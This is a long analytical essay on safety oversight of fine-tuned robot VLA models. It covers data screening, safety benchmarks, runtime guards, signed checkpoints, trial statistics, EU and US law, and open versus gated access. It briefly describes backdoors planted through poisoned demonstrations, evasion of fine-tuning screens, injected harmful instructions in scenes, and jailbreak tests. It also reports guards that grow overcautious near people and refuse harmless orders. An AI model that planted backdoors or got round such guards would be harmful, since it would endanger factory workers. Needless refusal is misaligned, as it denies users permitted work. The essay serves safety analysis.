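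The provider would also have to design a test that works for many robots and jobs, and keep it up to date. It might worry that publishing a pass mark would make it look responsible for every cell that passed. In its current model card for N1.7, NVIDIA advises repeated testing with data from the intended use before deployment, but leaves users to decide what to test and what standard to apply. Making that advice compulsory would conflict with OpenMDW, under which NVIDIA would let integrators use the model without restriction.

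## Can a provider keep safety checks in the loop?

A licence can demand a safety test, but the provider may never learn whether anyone ran it. Gated fine-tuning promises something firmer, because the provider stays involved and can do the checking itself. That promise depends on three premises:

1. The provider has a moment at which it can refuse to train the model, hand it over or let it run.
2. The provider's check measures what matters on the integrator's robot.
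3. The check still binds when the robot is running in the factory.

An ordinary open-weight download fails on all three, because the provider can no longer refuse anything once the integrator has the files. Hosted fine-tuning does better, but how much better depends on which checks the provider runs.

### When a provider can refuse

Google can turn a company away when it applies, uploads recordings or asks for the finished checkpoint. Physical Intelligence opened a waitlist for its newest models on 13 October 2026, according to its announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Customers upload their recordings, start the fine-tuning on computers that Physical Intelligence manages, and run the fine-tuned model through its servers. Physical Intelligence now has the same opportunities as Google to turn a company away, and it could also refuse individual requests from a working robot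 because the weights stay on its servers. Generalist, another robotics start-up, opened a waitlist on the same day, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*.

A provider also needs grounds for refusing. In the cycle that Physical Intelligence describes, customers record demonstrations, train a model, try it on their own robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. The failures it mentions are task failures, such as a manufactured part landing in the wrong position. The robot maker Almond repeated this cycle for four days to train a model that smooths the rough edges of spacers. An integrator working at that pace could produce several checkpoints in a week, so a safety check that took a month would be too slow. If the provider refused too often, the integrator could switch to an open-weight model.

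### Screening the demonstrations

A provider that receives the packing cell's 100 recordings could screen them before training starts. Software could measure the speed and path of the robot's arms in each run, and a vision-language model could describe the video. These checks would probably find a run in which the operator swung one past a colleague's face. The provider could also compare the recordings with the integrator's application to find gaps, such as the fact that no run shows a hand in the carton, and ask for more recordings.

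Unsafe habits are much harder to find when they look like ordinary motion. Suppose the operator always takes the shortest path from tray to carton, low over the edge of the bench. All 100 runs look tidy because nobody was standing there during the recording. The model then learns to sweep across the spot where a worker will later lean in. Deliberate tampering may be harder still to spot. Li and colleagues warn that a small fraction of corrupted demonstrations can plant hidden behaviour in a model that still does its normal job well. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) notes that users can also evade the screening of language-model fine-tuning data, and that a few examples designed for the purpose can compromise a model's safety training.

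Even perfect screening of recordings would miss the danger that Chen and colleagues found, because their models learned hazardous tasks from recordings that were all safe. Screening can give a provider grounds to reject a bad dataset, but a clean dataset is weak evidence that the trained model will be safe. Google and Physical Intelligence both receive customers' recordings and could screen them, but as far as their public descriptions show, neither does so for safety.

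### Controlling what the training changes

A provider that runs the training can freeze parts of the model, which keeps them fixed while the rest is trained. It might freeze the vision-language part, which recognises objects, and train only the network that produces movement. Physical Intelligence's open-source code lets users train only a small set of added weights, although the company offers this option to save memory.

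Freezing might stop the packing cell's model from losing its ability to tell a box cutter from a bracket. Karne and Balaji's experiments give some reason to want that, since robot training blurred their models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. But a model that recognises a blade could still pack it, because the movement network learns to put whatever lies in the tray into the carton, and the integrator has to train that network for the cell to work. A tendency to hold still near a hand would probably depend on the same network. Freezing could also make it harder to adapt the model to unfamiliar arms.

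The provider could instead change what the training rewards. *ShieldVLA* trains a second network to estimate, from camera images, whether the robot can still avoid danger. The training rewards progress on the task while the robot can, and rewards getting back to safety when the robot is near an unsafe state. A vision-language model scores the images for danger, so nobody has to label them by hand. In tests on five benchmarks, the method reduced the accumulated penalty for safety violations by 57% on average, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher than an earlier method's, SafeVLA.

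*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports a smaller gain from training π0.5 to prefer the safer of two recorded runs. The model's safety rate on one set of simulated tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, so about one run in eleven was still unsafe. Both methods are research proposals. A provider that hosts the fine-tuning could apply one of them as the last step of every job, so that the integrator's training could not undo it. In the packing cell, if the provider had included hands among the dangers, this could teach the arms to retreat from a hand even though none of the 100 recordings shows one.

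### The newest semantic-safety tests

Google has published several tests of semantic safety under the name ASIMOV. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) released the first with *Generating Robot Constitutions*. It is a large collection of questions for models that serve as a robot's planner. Karne and Balaji point out that it tests whether a model judges a situation to be safe, without any robot carrying out the action.

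*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark with three parts. The first tests whether a model can judge how serious a risk is, using reports of injuries treated in American hospitals, such as a three-year-old found with a pill from his grandmother's pill case. The second tests whether the model respects the limits of a particular robot body, such as the heaviest box it can lift. The third tests whether the model notices a danger developing in a video in time. The models did worse with images and video than with text, and small or fast models did worse than large ones.

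According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, the leading general models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, violated physical limits in at least 30% of cases. Those models are now more than a year old, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports in its model card for ER 2 that this newer planner improved significantly at following safety instructions and monitoring human safety.

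Google released ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It tests a planner that controls a robot by calling other software, including a VLA. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. In the packing cell, a good planner would refuse to call the VLA to pack a leaking bottle. Parada's announcement includes no scores.

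The ASIMOV tests evaluate the planner, but the integrator fine-tunes the VLA below it. None of the tests involves a VLA moving anything, and a VLA that outputs only movement couldn't answer their questions. A provider that used only these tests would get the same score before and after the integrator's training, even if the arms had become much more dangerous.

Two other benchmarks test how the robot acts in a scene. HazardArena, the set of paired safe and dangerous tasks by Chen and colleagues, records whether the robot approaches the object, reaches the point where harm is nearly unavoidable, and completes the task. The middle stage matters because a clumsy robot can look safe in a test that counts only completed tasks. Such a test would record no hazard if the packing cell's arm carried a blade to a carton where a worker had a hand and then dropped the blade.

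The newest of these tests is RoboRisk, which *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced in November. Some of its instructions are dangerous in themselves, such as putting a phone into water. Others are harmless but need a careful route, as when a laptop stands between a cup and its coaster. In other tasks, something changes partway through, such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket, or a note in the scene contains a harmful instruction. The last kind depends on memory. For example, the robot moves a pan that is being heated and is later told to hand it to someone. *LEASH* counts a run as harmful if it causes harm or creates a clear risk of it, even if the robot completes the task.

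| Test | Who or what it examines | Size | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV-2.0 | A planner answering questions | Three parts | At least 30% violations of physical limits by leading 2025 models |
| ASIMOV-Agentic | A planner directing a VLA | Not in the announcement | No scores in the announcement |
| ASIMOV-Jailbreak | A planner under pressure from a user | 1,500 prompts | Safe behaviour 98.8% of the time with Gemini 4 Argon, 73.5% with ER 2 |
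| HazardArena | A fine-tuned VLA moving a robot | 51 scenarios | π0 completed 39.6% of hazardous tasks on a real arm |
| RoboRisk | General models controlling a robot | 92 simulated and 13 real tasks | Harm in 9.06% to 76.92% of runs, depending on the model |

A provider could adapt HazardArena or RoboRisk to the packing cell by replacing the phones and pans with blades, bottles and a dummy hand. However, RoboRisk's published results are mostly for general models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which control the robot directly, so the results don't show how a fine-tuned VLA would score.

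No published study seems to have run any ASIMOV test before and after an integrator's fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues come closest by comparing early and final checkpoints, but a provider would need to start with a general model that already moves competently and measure how fine-tuning changes its behaviour around hazards.

Such a comparison would take many trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that an 80% chance of telling a 60% rate from a 70% rate requires about 356 trials of each model. If the general model backed away from a hand 70% of the time, the provider would need about 712 trials in total to have that chance of detecting a drop to 60% after fine-tuning. At two minutes each, that is about 24 hours of continuous testing for a single hazard.

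### How many clean trials are enough

Testing only the finished checkpoint is cheaper. Suppose the packing cell's arms complete *n* trials with a dummy hand in the carton and never hit it. The true collision rate could still be above zero. The usual approach is to find the highest rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. Setting the formula from the licence test, $(1-p)^n$, equal to 0.05, with *p* as the collision rate, gives

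$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. The table shows how slowly it falls.

| Trials with no collision | Highest plausible collision rate | Time at two minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 40 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

If workers reach into the cartons ten times per shift, 50 collision-free trials can't rule out a collision roughly every two shifts, and 300 can't rule out one every ten shifts. The trials must also include people reaching in, so thousands of successful packing runs with nobody near the bench would not lower the upper bound on the collision rate.

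A single collision in 50 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 5.8% to about 9.1%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same method to certify robot control software, and sets the required confidence separately from the highest acceptable failure rate. The software passes only if its upper bound is below the acceptable rate. A provider can't derive that rate from statistics. The factory might accept 1% for a soft bump from a slow arm, but it should insist on a far lower rate when the robot packs an open blade beside someone's hand.

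Better statistical methods can save some trials. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) provides software that computes the tightest possible bounds from a small number of robot runs. *Physical AI* describes a method for comparing two models that can stop as soon as the answer is clear, which reduces trials by up to 32%. But when there have been no failures, lowering the bound in the table would require more evidence or additional assumptions.

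The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. Fifty runs in one afternoon with the same dummy hand in the same position are closer to one trial than to 50 independent ones. The result doesn't carry over to conditions the test left out, such as dark gloves or low winter sun. The trial count also restarts at zero with each new checkpoint.

Certified safety equipment has to meet a far stricter standard. ISO 13849-1, one of the standards that Jindal and colleagues mention, grades safety functions by reliability, and its second-highest grade allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this for a VLA by testing alone would take about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. The provider's test therefore can't replace the scanner at the bench. It is more useful for hazards that the scanner can't recognise, such as the blade or the leaking bottle.

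### Testing without the integrator's robot

To run 300 trials on the packing cell, a provider would need the same two arms, grippers, cameras and trays, and similar lighting. It could buy the arms, but it couldn't copy every customer's bench. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) varied the scene, the camera view and the wording of instructions separately, and found that changes to the scene and the view made robots far less safe, while ordinary rewording had much less effect. According to *Physical AI*, changing how often the model sends commands, or how much of the recent past it sees, also changes the system under test. A checkpoint that passes on the provider's fast servers might therefore behave differently on a slower computer at the cell.

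Simulation could reduce the problem. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes Google's work on automated red-teaming, which would continuously search for weaknesses in its robot models at large scale. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google's Gemini Robotics team, proposes testing the models in video generated by another model. In principle, a provider could start from a photograph of the packing bench and add a hand or a box cutter. But the video model would have to predict correctly what happens when a gripper touches a loose bag of screws, and an error could hide a real collision or show one that wouldn't happen.

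*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. The tester uses the real trials to measure the simulator's error and correct the simulated results. This method is promising for success rates, which a few dozen real trials can estimate roughly. It is less useful for rare collisions, because that many trials may contain none, leaving the tester with little evidence about whether the simulator gets collisions right.

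A provider that hosts the model could test on the integrator's own robot instead of copying the bench. It would run the new checkpoint on its servers, send the integrator a list of scenes to set up with a dummy hand, and watch through the cell's cameras. The results would come from the arms the integrator actually uses, and the integrator would find them hard to fake. Google's and Physical Intelligence's services already have most of what such a test needs, but neither company has announced one. The integrator would have to supply ten hours of staff time for 300 trials, and the network would add a delay that a local copy of the model wouldn't have.

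### Guards that watch the running robot

Tests before handover can't cover every object that ends up in a tray, so a provider might also want to check the robot while it works. Google already sells a model, ER 2, that can do part of this. It can monitor live video for spills, slips and misplaced objects during a task, according to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*.

LEASH, a safeguard proposed by Zhu and colleagues, checks the robot at three points. In the packing cell, the first check would examine the typed order and camera images together, and could reject "pack everything in the left tray" if a bottle there was leaking. The second would review each movement the planner proposed. The third would act just before a step that is hard to reverse, such as opening the gripper to drop a blade into a carton. Permission covers only the current step. Only the first check can end the whole job,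 so if a later check blocks a step, the planner has to find another way.

In tests, LEASH reduced harm with all six general models, and four of the models caused none on the real robot. But there were only 13 real-robot tasks. If each model tried each one once, a model that caused no harm could still have a true harm rate of about 21%.

Some of the general models also became too cautious when people were near the real robot, although they worked smoothly in similar simulations. This would be a serious problem at the packing bench, where people are always near. If a guard kept stopping the arms needlessly, the factory's staff would probably find a way to turn it off.

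Guards that read only the instruction can miss a harmful purpose that is implied rather than stated. Karne and Balaji tested three, with requests such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. The guards caught 92% to 98% of requests that stated the harmful purpose outright, but no more than 6% of those that only implied it. People recognised the purpose in 82% of the implied requests. Most of the guards could catch the majority of implied requests only by also flagging about 10% of harmless robot instructions. At that rate, a factory that typed 30 harmless orders a day would have about three refused.

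Other guards check movements. *Pre-VLA* (2026) uses a small network to check each short batch of movements before the robot carries it out, and has the VLA generate another batch if it finds a problem. *ActFovea* (2026) compares what the cameras show with what the arms have just done. In the packing cell, it could detect that the video had frozen and the arms were acting on an old image of an empty carton. With delayed images, it raised the robot's success rate by 9.8 percentage points. Both leave the VLA unchanged, so a provider could supply them alongside a fine-tuned checkpoint, but for now they are research projects.

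Google DeepMind compares its layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, since none is perfect but together they can stop an accident. The layers can still fail together if their holes line up. For example, the VLA, planner and guard in the packing cell might all rely on the same two cameras, in which case none of them could detect a blade under a bag of screws.

### Fast robots, slow checks and broken connections

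The most careful checks are also the slowest. Zhu and colleagues first built their guard with GPT-6 Luna, a general model. Each check took about 20 seconds, and a task needed ten or more checks. They then switched to new models that only choose between set answers and respond much faster. Planning can also be slow. In an NVIDIA test they cite, GPT-6 Astra took about 285 times as long as π0.5 to respond to each request.

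A moving robot can't wait that long. Even a half-second delay could cause a serious accident, according to Understanding Robots. An arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second travels about 12 centimetres in that time. The guard that Chen and colleagues tested updated its assessment about every 20 steps. At 15 steps a second, the same arm could move a third of a metre between updates, far enough to reach someone's hand. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends that developers report a guard's delay and number of interventions along with its safety gains, because a guard can do well on one measure by doing badly on another.

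Running the checks on the provider's servers adds the risk of a lost connection. Physical Intelligence reported that most of its first customers ran their robots through its servers, but some had network trouble. Sunday Robotics, which makes a humanoid for the home, moved its model from the cloud onto the robot because unreliable home Wi-Fi was hurting its performance. Physical Intelligence and Generalist both ask applicants whether they need to run the model locally.

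A provider could divide the safety checks by how quickly each must respond. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) proposes a fast monitor that watches for events such as a person entering the workspace and can stop the robot without waiting for the slower planner. In the packing cell, the factory changes the instruction only when it changes orders, so a powerful model on the provider's server could spend 20 seconds checking each new order without slowing the arms. A small local guard could then check the movements, and the certified scanner would protect people independently of both.

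But a provider has much less control over checks that run in the factory. The provider can't see a local guard working or correct it until the next update, and the integrator can remove it. ASIMOV-2.0 showed that small models also tend to be worse at judging danger. A hosted check is harder to bypass if the robot refuses to move without its approval, but that brings back the network dependence that Google built On-Device to avoid.

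### Locked checkpoints, usage reports and withdrawal

A provider could try to keep some control by having the robot run only checkpoints it has approved. It would add a digital signature to each one, which is a code that stops matching if anyone changes the file. The computer at the robot cell would load only checkpoints with a valid signature. If the integrator retrained the model for a new bracket on its own machine, the new version wouldn't run until the provider had tested and signed it. The provider would again be able to refuse each fine-tuned version.

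A lock that accepts only signed checkpoints fails if the integrator can switch it off, and the integrator normally controls the computer. The provider would need the maker of the computer or the robot to build the lock in. It has a commercial reason to ask, since the same lock could protect both the safety test and the model's weights. Understanding Robots points out that weights are easy to steal when a model runs on another company's hardware. But a signature proves only that the file is unchanged. If the integrator moved a camera or raised the arms' speed, the approved checkpoint would still load and might no longer be safe. Signed checkpoints seem to be only a proposal for robot models.

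Usage reports could reveal problems after installation. The cell would record each order, each refusal by a guard and each time the scanner stopped the arms, and send the totals when it had a connection. If emergency stops doubled after a new checkpoint, the provider would have a reason to investigate. Reports from many factories could provide far more evidence about rare events than any test before handover, but they would miss a near collision that no sensor detected, and a factory might not want to share its production records. Hosted services produce much of this information automatically, but with offline robots the provider depends on the customer to share it.

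Withdrawing a faulty checkpoint is simple when the provider hosts it, as long as the arms stop in a safe position. For a robot that runs offline, the provider would need to issue a key that expires unless the cell renews it. A key that lasted a day would let the packing cell keep working through most network failures, but a faulty checkpoint could also keep running for up to a day after the provider withdrew it.

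## What the law already requires of an integrator who fine-tunes

In the European Union, the legal duty to deliver a safe machine falls mainly on the packing cell's integrator, which might make a further check by Google or NVIDIA unnecessary. The rules deal well with collisions, but they cover semantic hazards, such as a blade packed beside someone's hand, only in general terms. They also give the integrator little right to the information it would need to assess these hazards.

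Several of these rules change between December 2026 and August 2028.

| Rule | Date | Effect on the packing cell |
|---|---|---|
| New Product Liability Directive | Products first sold or put into use after 9 December 2026 | An injured person can claim compensation without proving carelessness |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | The integrator must assess the cell and declare that it complies |
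| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 | Almost none, since a 2026 amendment took machinery out |
| New machinery requirements for high-risk AI | By 2 August 2028 | Perhaps none, because the cell may not count as high-risk |

A cell delivered in the last week of December 2026 would come under the new liability rules but the old machinery directive.

### The integrator as manufacturer

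The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a machine as linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application. Two bare robot arms are usually only "partly completed machinery" because they can't perform a specific application by themselves. They become a machine when the integrator adds grippers, cameras and a model for packing cartons. An integrator that sells the resulting cell under its own name is the manufacturer, as is a factory that builds such a cell for its own use.

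The first round of fine-tuning is part of making the machine, so the integrator is responsible for whatever the 100 demonstrations did to the model. It must carry out a risk assessment, which means setting the limits of use, identifying hazards, estimating how likely and how severe an injury would be, and reducing the risks. It must remove hazards by design where it can, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings. It must also consider misuse that follows from predictable human behaviour. Finally, it must write the technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

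For most machinery, the manufacturer does this assessment itself. An independent body has to take part when a machine relies on "self-evolving" machine learning for a safety function, meaning one that reduces a risk to people. If a certified scanner protects the workers' hands and the VLA only packs, the integrator can probably assess the cell alone. If the integrator removed the scanner and relied on the VLA to stop the robot near hands, it would probably need the independent body. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a checkpoint with fixed weights qualifies.

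This is a sensible incentive to use a scanner, but it also means that nobody outside the integrator's company has to examine the model.

Providers have a similar reason to limit their safety claims. Software sold separately to perform a safety function can count as a safety component, and its seller then takes on a manufacturer's duties. A guard model marketed as protection for workers could qualify. Google and NVIDIA tell users to add their own safeguards, so their VLAs probably don't count as safety components.

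### When retraining makes someone else the manufacturer

If the factory's own staff retrain the model a year later, the factory becomes the manufacturer only if the retraining is a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation. A modification is substantial if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and dealing with that risk requires either new protective devices that alter the existing safety control system or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

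If the retrained arms reach further across the bench, the factory might have to add a second scanner and reprogram the safety controller. That would probably be a substantial modification, so the factory would have to assess the changed cell and declare it compliant.

The factory would probably not become the manufacturer, however, if the arms move as before but the model has learned to pack open blades, as the experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest it might. The cell would be more dangerous, but the remedy could be a guard model that refuses the order, and installing one needn't alter the safety control system and has nothing to do with the machine's stability. The factory would still have an employer's general duty to protect its staff.

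An integrator can avoid some of this uncertainty by planning for retraining. Its documentation could allow retraining for new brackets of similar size and weight, and require a set of hazard tests each time. The manufacturer would then have foreseen the change, and the original risk assessment would have to cover it.

The Regulation makes retraining easier to trace. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software. After an accident, an inspector should be able to use that record to find out whether someone had replaced the checkpoint, but the provider has no right to see it.

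### What robot safety standards measure

ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, turns the general duty into engineering requirements. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, which is the integrator's job. The 2025 edition added the rules for robots that share space with people, which were previously in ISO/TS 15066. Following a standard is voluntary, but if the EU has officially listed it, a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

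One method is to stop the arms before a person can reach them. A simplified version of the minimum distance is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C$$

$v_h$ is the person's speed, normally taken as 1.6 metres per second, and $v_r$ is the arm's speed. $T_r$ is the system's reaction time, $T_s$ is the arm's stopping time, and $B$ is how far the arm travels while stopping. $C$ allows for reaching past the sensor and for measurement errors. If the packing cell's arms move at 0.25 metres per second, react in 0.1 seconds and stop in another 0.4, the distance is about 88 centimetres plus $C$.

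People at the packing bench often stand closer than that, so the integrator may choose to limit the force of a collision instead. ISO/TS 15066 suggests a maximum of 140 newtons when a robot clamps a hand and 65 newtons when it clamps the face. A technician can measure these forces with a gauge.

If certified controls enforce these limits, the limits hold whichever checkpoint the robot runs, so a provider's collision test would add little for a cell that meets the standard.

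The force limit assumes fairly blunt contact, but an arm holding a box cutter could injure someone at well below 140 newtons. Integrators have to consider dangerous workpieces, so a cell designed to pack blades would get extra protection. The harder cases are a cutter that a worker leaves among the brackets and a typed order to pack everything in the left tray. An integrator could reasonably foresee both, so the legal duty probably covers them. However, the standard sets no number of trials, list of objects or pass mark for testing how a learned model responds.

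Some semantic hazards fall outside the machinery rules. The safety requirements in the Machinery Regulation define a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a robot that throws away someone's valuables does not create one. The requirements also focus on people in or around the machine, so a customer who opens a carton and cuts a finger on a blade the robot packed would have to rely on other laws.

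IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports plans for a separate request to standards bodies on AI in machinery. Until such standards exist, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and should consider the state of science to avoid liability. On that view, an integrator might find it hard to ignore the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

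### Who pays after an accident

The new Product Liability Directive gives the integrator a financial reason to look for such faults. According to a European Parliament summary, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A worker injured by the packing cell could claim compensation from the integrator by showing that the cell was defective and caused the injury, without proving negligence.

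The provider could also be liable. The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers, according to the recitals published by Lexaris. But the law treats a product that has been substantially modified through software as newly supplied, according to DataGuidance. Google or NVIDIA could argue that the general model was sound and that the integrator's fine-tuning caused the defect. Without a test of the model before and after fine-tuning, neither side could easily prove the cause.

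The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A university that published a VLA for research would have a good claim to this exemption. NVIDIA's claim is weaker, since GR00T helps it sell processors and the N1.7 licence restricts changes to safeguards. Users must also give contact details to download the vision-language part, and IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial. Under the OpenMDW licence, NVIDIA would still have a commercial interest in releasing GR00T.

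If a provider is exempt, the integrator has to bear the claim alone. NVIDIA's disclaimers and indemnities may determine whether NVIDIA or the integrator pays, but they don't bind a worker who never agreed to them.

A provider that keeps more control over its model may also keep more liability. According to heise online's *manufacturers of software and AI soon be liable for their products*, a manufacturer that can still supply software updates remains in control of the product and can be liable for its faults. This applies most clearly to a hosted model, which the provider can correct at any time, and less clearly to a downloaded one, because NVIDIA can replace the file on its website but not the copy in a factory.

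In the United States, no federal rule requires an integrator to certify a robot cell before selling it. Federal workplace law makes the employer, here the factory, mainly responsible for guarding dangerous machinery and protecting staff from recognised serious hazards. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218, is voluntary, although inspectors and courts can use it as evidence of good practice. An injured worker usually receives workers' compensation and can't sue the employer for negligence, so they are more likely to sue the integrator or the robot maker under state product liability law. Courts have not settled whether a downloadable model counts as a product. American integrators therefore have strong reasons to prevent collisions, but no more guidance than European ones on testing a fine-tuned VLA for semantic safety.

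### Article 25 and the information gap

Under European machinery law, a company that sells partly completed machinery, such as robot arms, has to give the integrator assembly instructions and a declaration of the safety requirements it has met. The supplier of the VLA has no such duty under these rules, although the model controls the arms' movements.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a company can take over as a system's "provider", the party legally responsible for it. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company can do so by putting its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original developer must then cooperate with the new provider.

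The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made that duty much more specific. The original developer must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. A developer that breaks these rules can be fined. The rules do not apply to a developer that has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

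Article 25 also requires suppliers of models and other components to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

But under the same amendment, Article 25 no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery. To avoid applying two sets of rules to one machine, legislators kept only a few provisions of the AI Act in force for such AI. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, logs and incident reporting, but they don't have to reflect Article 25.

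EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the stated aim was to reorganise manufacturers' obligations without removing them. It adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The developer's duty to cooperate seems unlikely to be kept, because the new requirements will go into an annex about machine design, not model suppliers' duties.

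The new requirements may not apply to the packing cell. They will cover only high-risk AI, and a machine's AI is high-risk only if the machine needs an independent assessment and the AI is a safety component. If the integrator is allowed to do its own assessment of the cell, the cell's AI is not high-risk.

Article 25 can still help integrators of surgical robots, because medical devices remain under the main AI Act rules. From August 2028, a company that adapts a VLA for high-risk surgical use could normally demand information about the model's failure modes and access for testing. But NVIDIA might be exempt for GR00T-H-N1.7, because it states that the model is not intended for clinical deployment.

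The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. For example, providers must give documentation to companies that build on their models, though many open-source releases are exempt. A VLA that only outputs movement probably doesn't qualify as a general-purpose model, although its vision-language part might. Fine-tuning would not normally make the integrator responsible for a new general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original model, and half an hour of fine-tuning on a gaming card uses far less.

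### What the integrator needs from the provider

To assess the packing cell properly, the integrator needs to know how the general model fails and whether fine-tuning made it worse. It also needs a fixed version to test, and a warning if someone finds a fault later. The open and gated routes each supply part of this.

| What the integrator needs | GR00T N1.7, open weights | Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, gated |
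|---|---|---|
| Known limits and failures | A model card that measures task success, plus any faults outsiders publish | A model card that describes limits but gives no collision rates |
| The general model, for comparison | Yes | Google has not made the terms public |
| A fixed copy of the tested checkpoint | Yes | Yes, by download, though Google has not described the format |
| Warnings about later faults | Public notices, if the integrator looks for them | Google can contact every tester |

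Licence conditions don't fill the gaps, because they impose duties on the integrator and not on the provider.

The provider of a hosted model could update it without asking, so it would also have to promise the integrator the right to stay on one version, notice of any change and time to repeat its tests. The integrator would also have to show that the robot arms stay safe if the connection is lost, as the Machinery Regulation requires.

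An integrator can ask for all of this in a contract, and the three items in the amended Article 25 would make a good starting list. A trusted tester can ask someone at Google, though a small integrator may have little bargaining power. Someone who downloads GR00T can't negotiate this way, but can measure the general model's failures directly, at their own expense, by putting a dummy hand in the carton.

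## What gating costs in openness and adoption

Gating gives the provider a chance to check what integrators do with its model, but integrators and factories face delays, have to upload recordings and come to depend on one supplier. Researchers can't repeat the provider's experiments or look for faults themselves. Each of these drawbacks needs to be measured separately.

### What each group gives up

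Google opened Gemini Robotics On-Device to testers on 24 June 2025, and on 1 December 2026 Google DeepMind's product page still invited companies to join a waitlist. Integrators outside the programme have gone more than 17 months without the model. The best measure of delay would be the share of applicants Google refuses and the usual wait for the others, but Google publishes neither.

NVIDIA's licences also caused a delay, although its weights were public. Integrators could download GR00T N1 in March 2025, but they couldn't use any GR00T model in production until N1.7 came out 13 months later. They could still prepare during that time. In *Clarification on GR00T License*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a research team asked whether it could give a corporate partner its fine-tuning methods and test results for N1, and was told it could as long as nobody deployed the model commercially. The packing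 cell's integrator could have spent those 13 months recording demonstrations and testing checkpoints, which a company on Google's waitlist can't do with On-Device.

The provider's rights over uploaded recordings matter more than the recordings' length. The packing cell's 100 demonstrations last an hour at most, but they may show a customer's unreleased parts. *Google DeepMind and Agile Robotics Combine Robotics Platforms* (Automation World, 2026) reports that Google's partnership with the robot maker Agile Robots will capture data from working robots to improve Google's models. Agile Robots is a research partner that trains and tests robots jointly with Google, so this doesn't show that Google uses ordinary testers' recordings in the same way. An integrator should still ask how its recordings will be used before uploading them, and one whose customer forbids sharing images of unreleased parts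 can't use the service.

Dependence on a supplier can be measured by how long it would take to move the cell to another model. Retraining might take a few hours if the integrator kept its own copies of the recordings. Repeating the safety tests would take longer, about ten hours for 300 trials of a single hazard. Open weights make the integrator less dependent on the provider's decisions, but GR00T users may still depend on NVIDIA for hardware. In January, NVIDIA (2026) quoted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presenting its open robot models as part of a "full stack" with its Jetson robot computers and CUDA, its software for programming its processors.

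Outsiders can't reproduce any of the published results for On-Device 2 without Google's permission. By contrast, anyone with a suitable computer can repeat wsagi's published test of a version of N1.7 that opens cabinets in a simulated kitchen. *GR00T-N1.7 · RoboCasa OpenCabinet (MimicGen two-stage)* supplies the checkpoint and the commands for 30 test runs with fixed random settings.

Public weights don't make everything reproducible. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open robotics library, offers Physical Intelligence's π₀.₅, but its *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* page notes that the public release left out parts of the original work, including subtask prediction and reinforcement learning. The developer robocurve published a checkpoint in *GR00T N1.7: bimanual YAM fine-tune on MolmoAct2 data* but kept the full log of training problems private.

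The number of independent studies of each model is a reasonable measure of how gating affects safety research. At least four of the safety papers described earlier used π0 or π0.5, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Karne and Balaji. Google relies more on internal review. Google DeepMind (2025) said at launch that one team assesses the effects of its robot models and an internal council reviews the assessments. Outsiders can't check either group's work on the VLA. They can test more of the planner, because Google has opened ER 2 to the public and UA.News reports that the ASIMOV-Jailbreak prompts are open too.

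### How many people use each model

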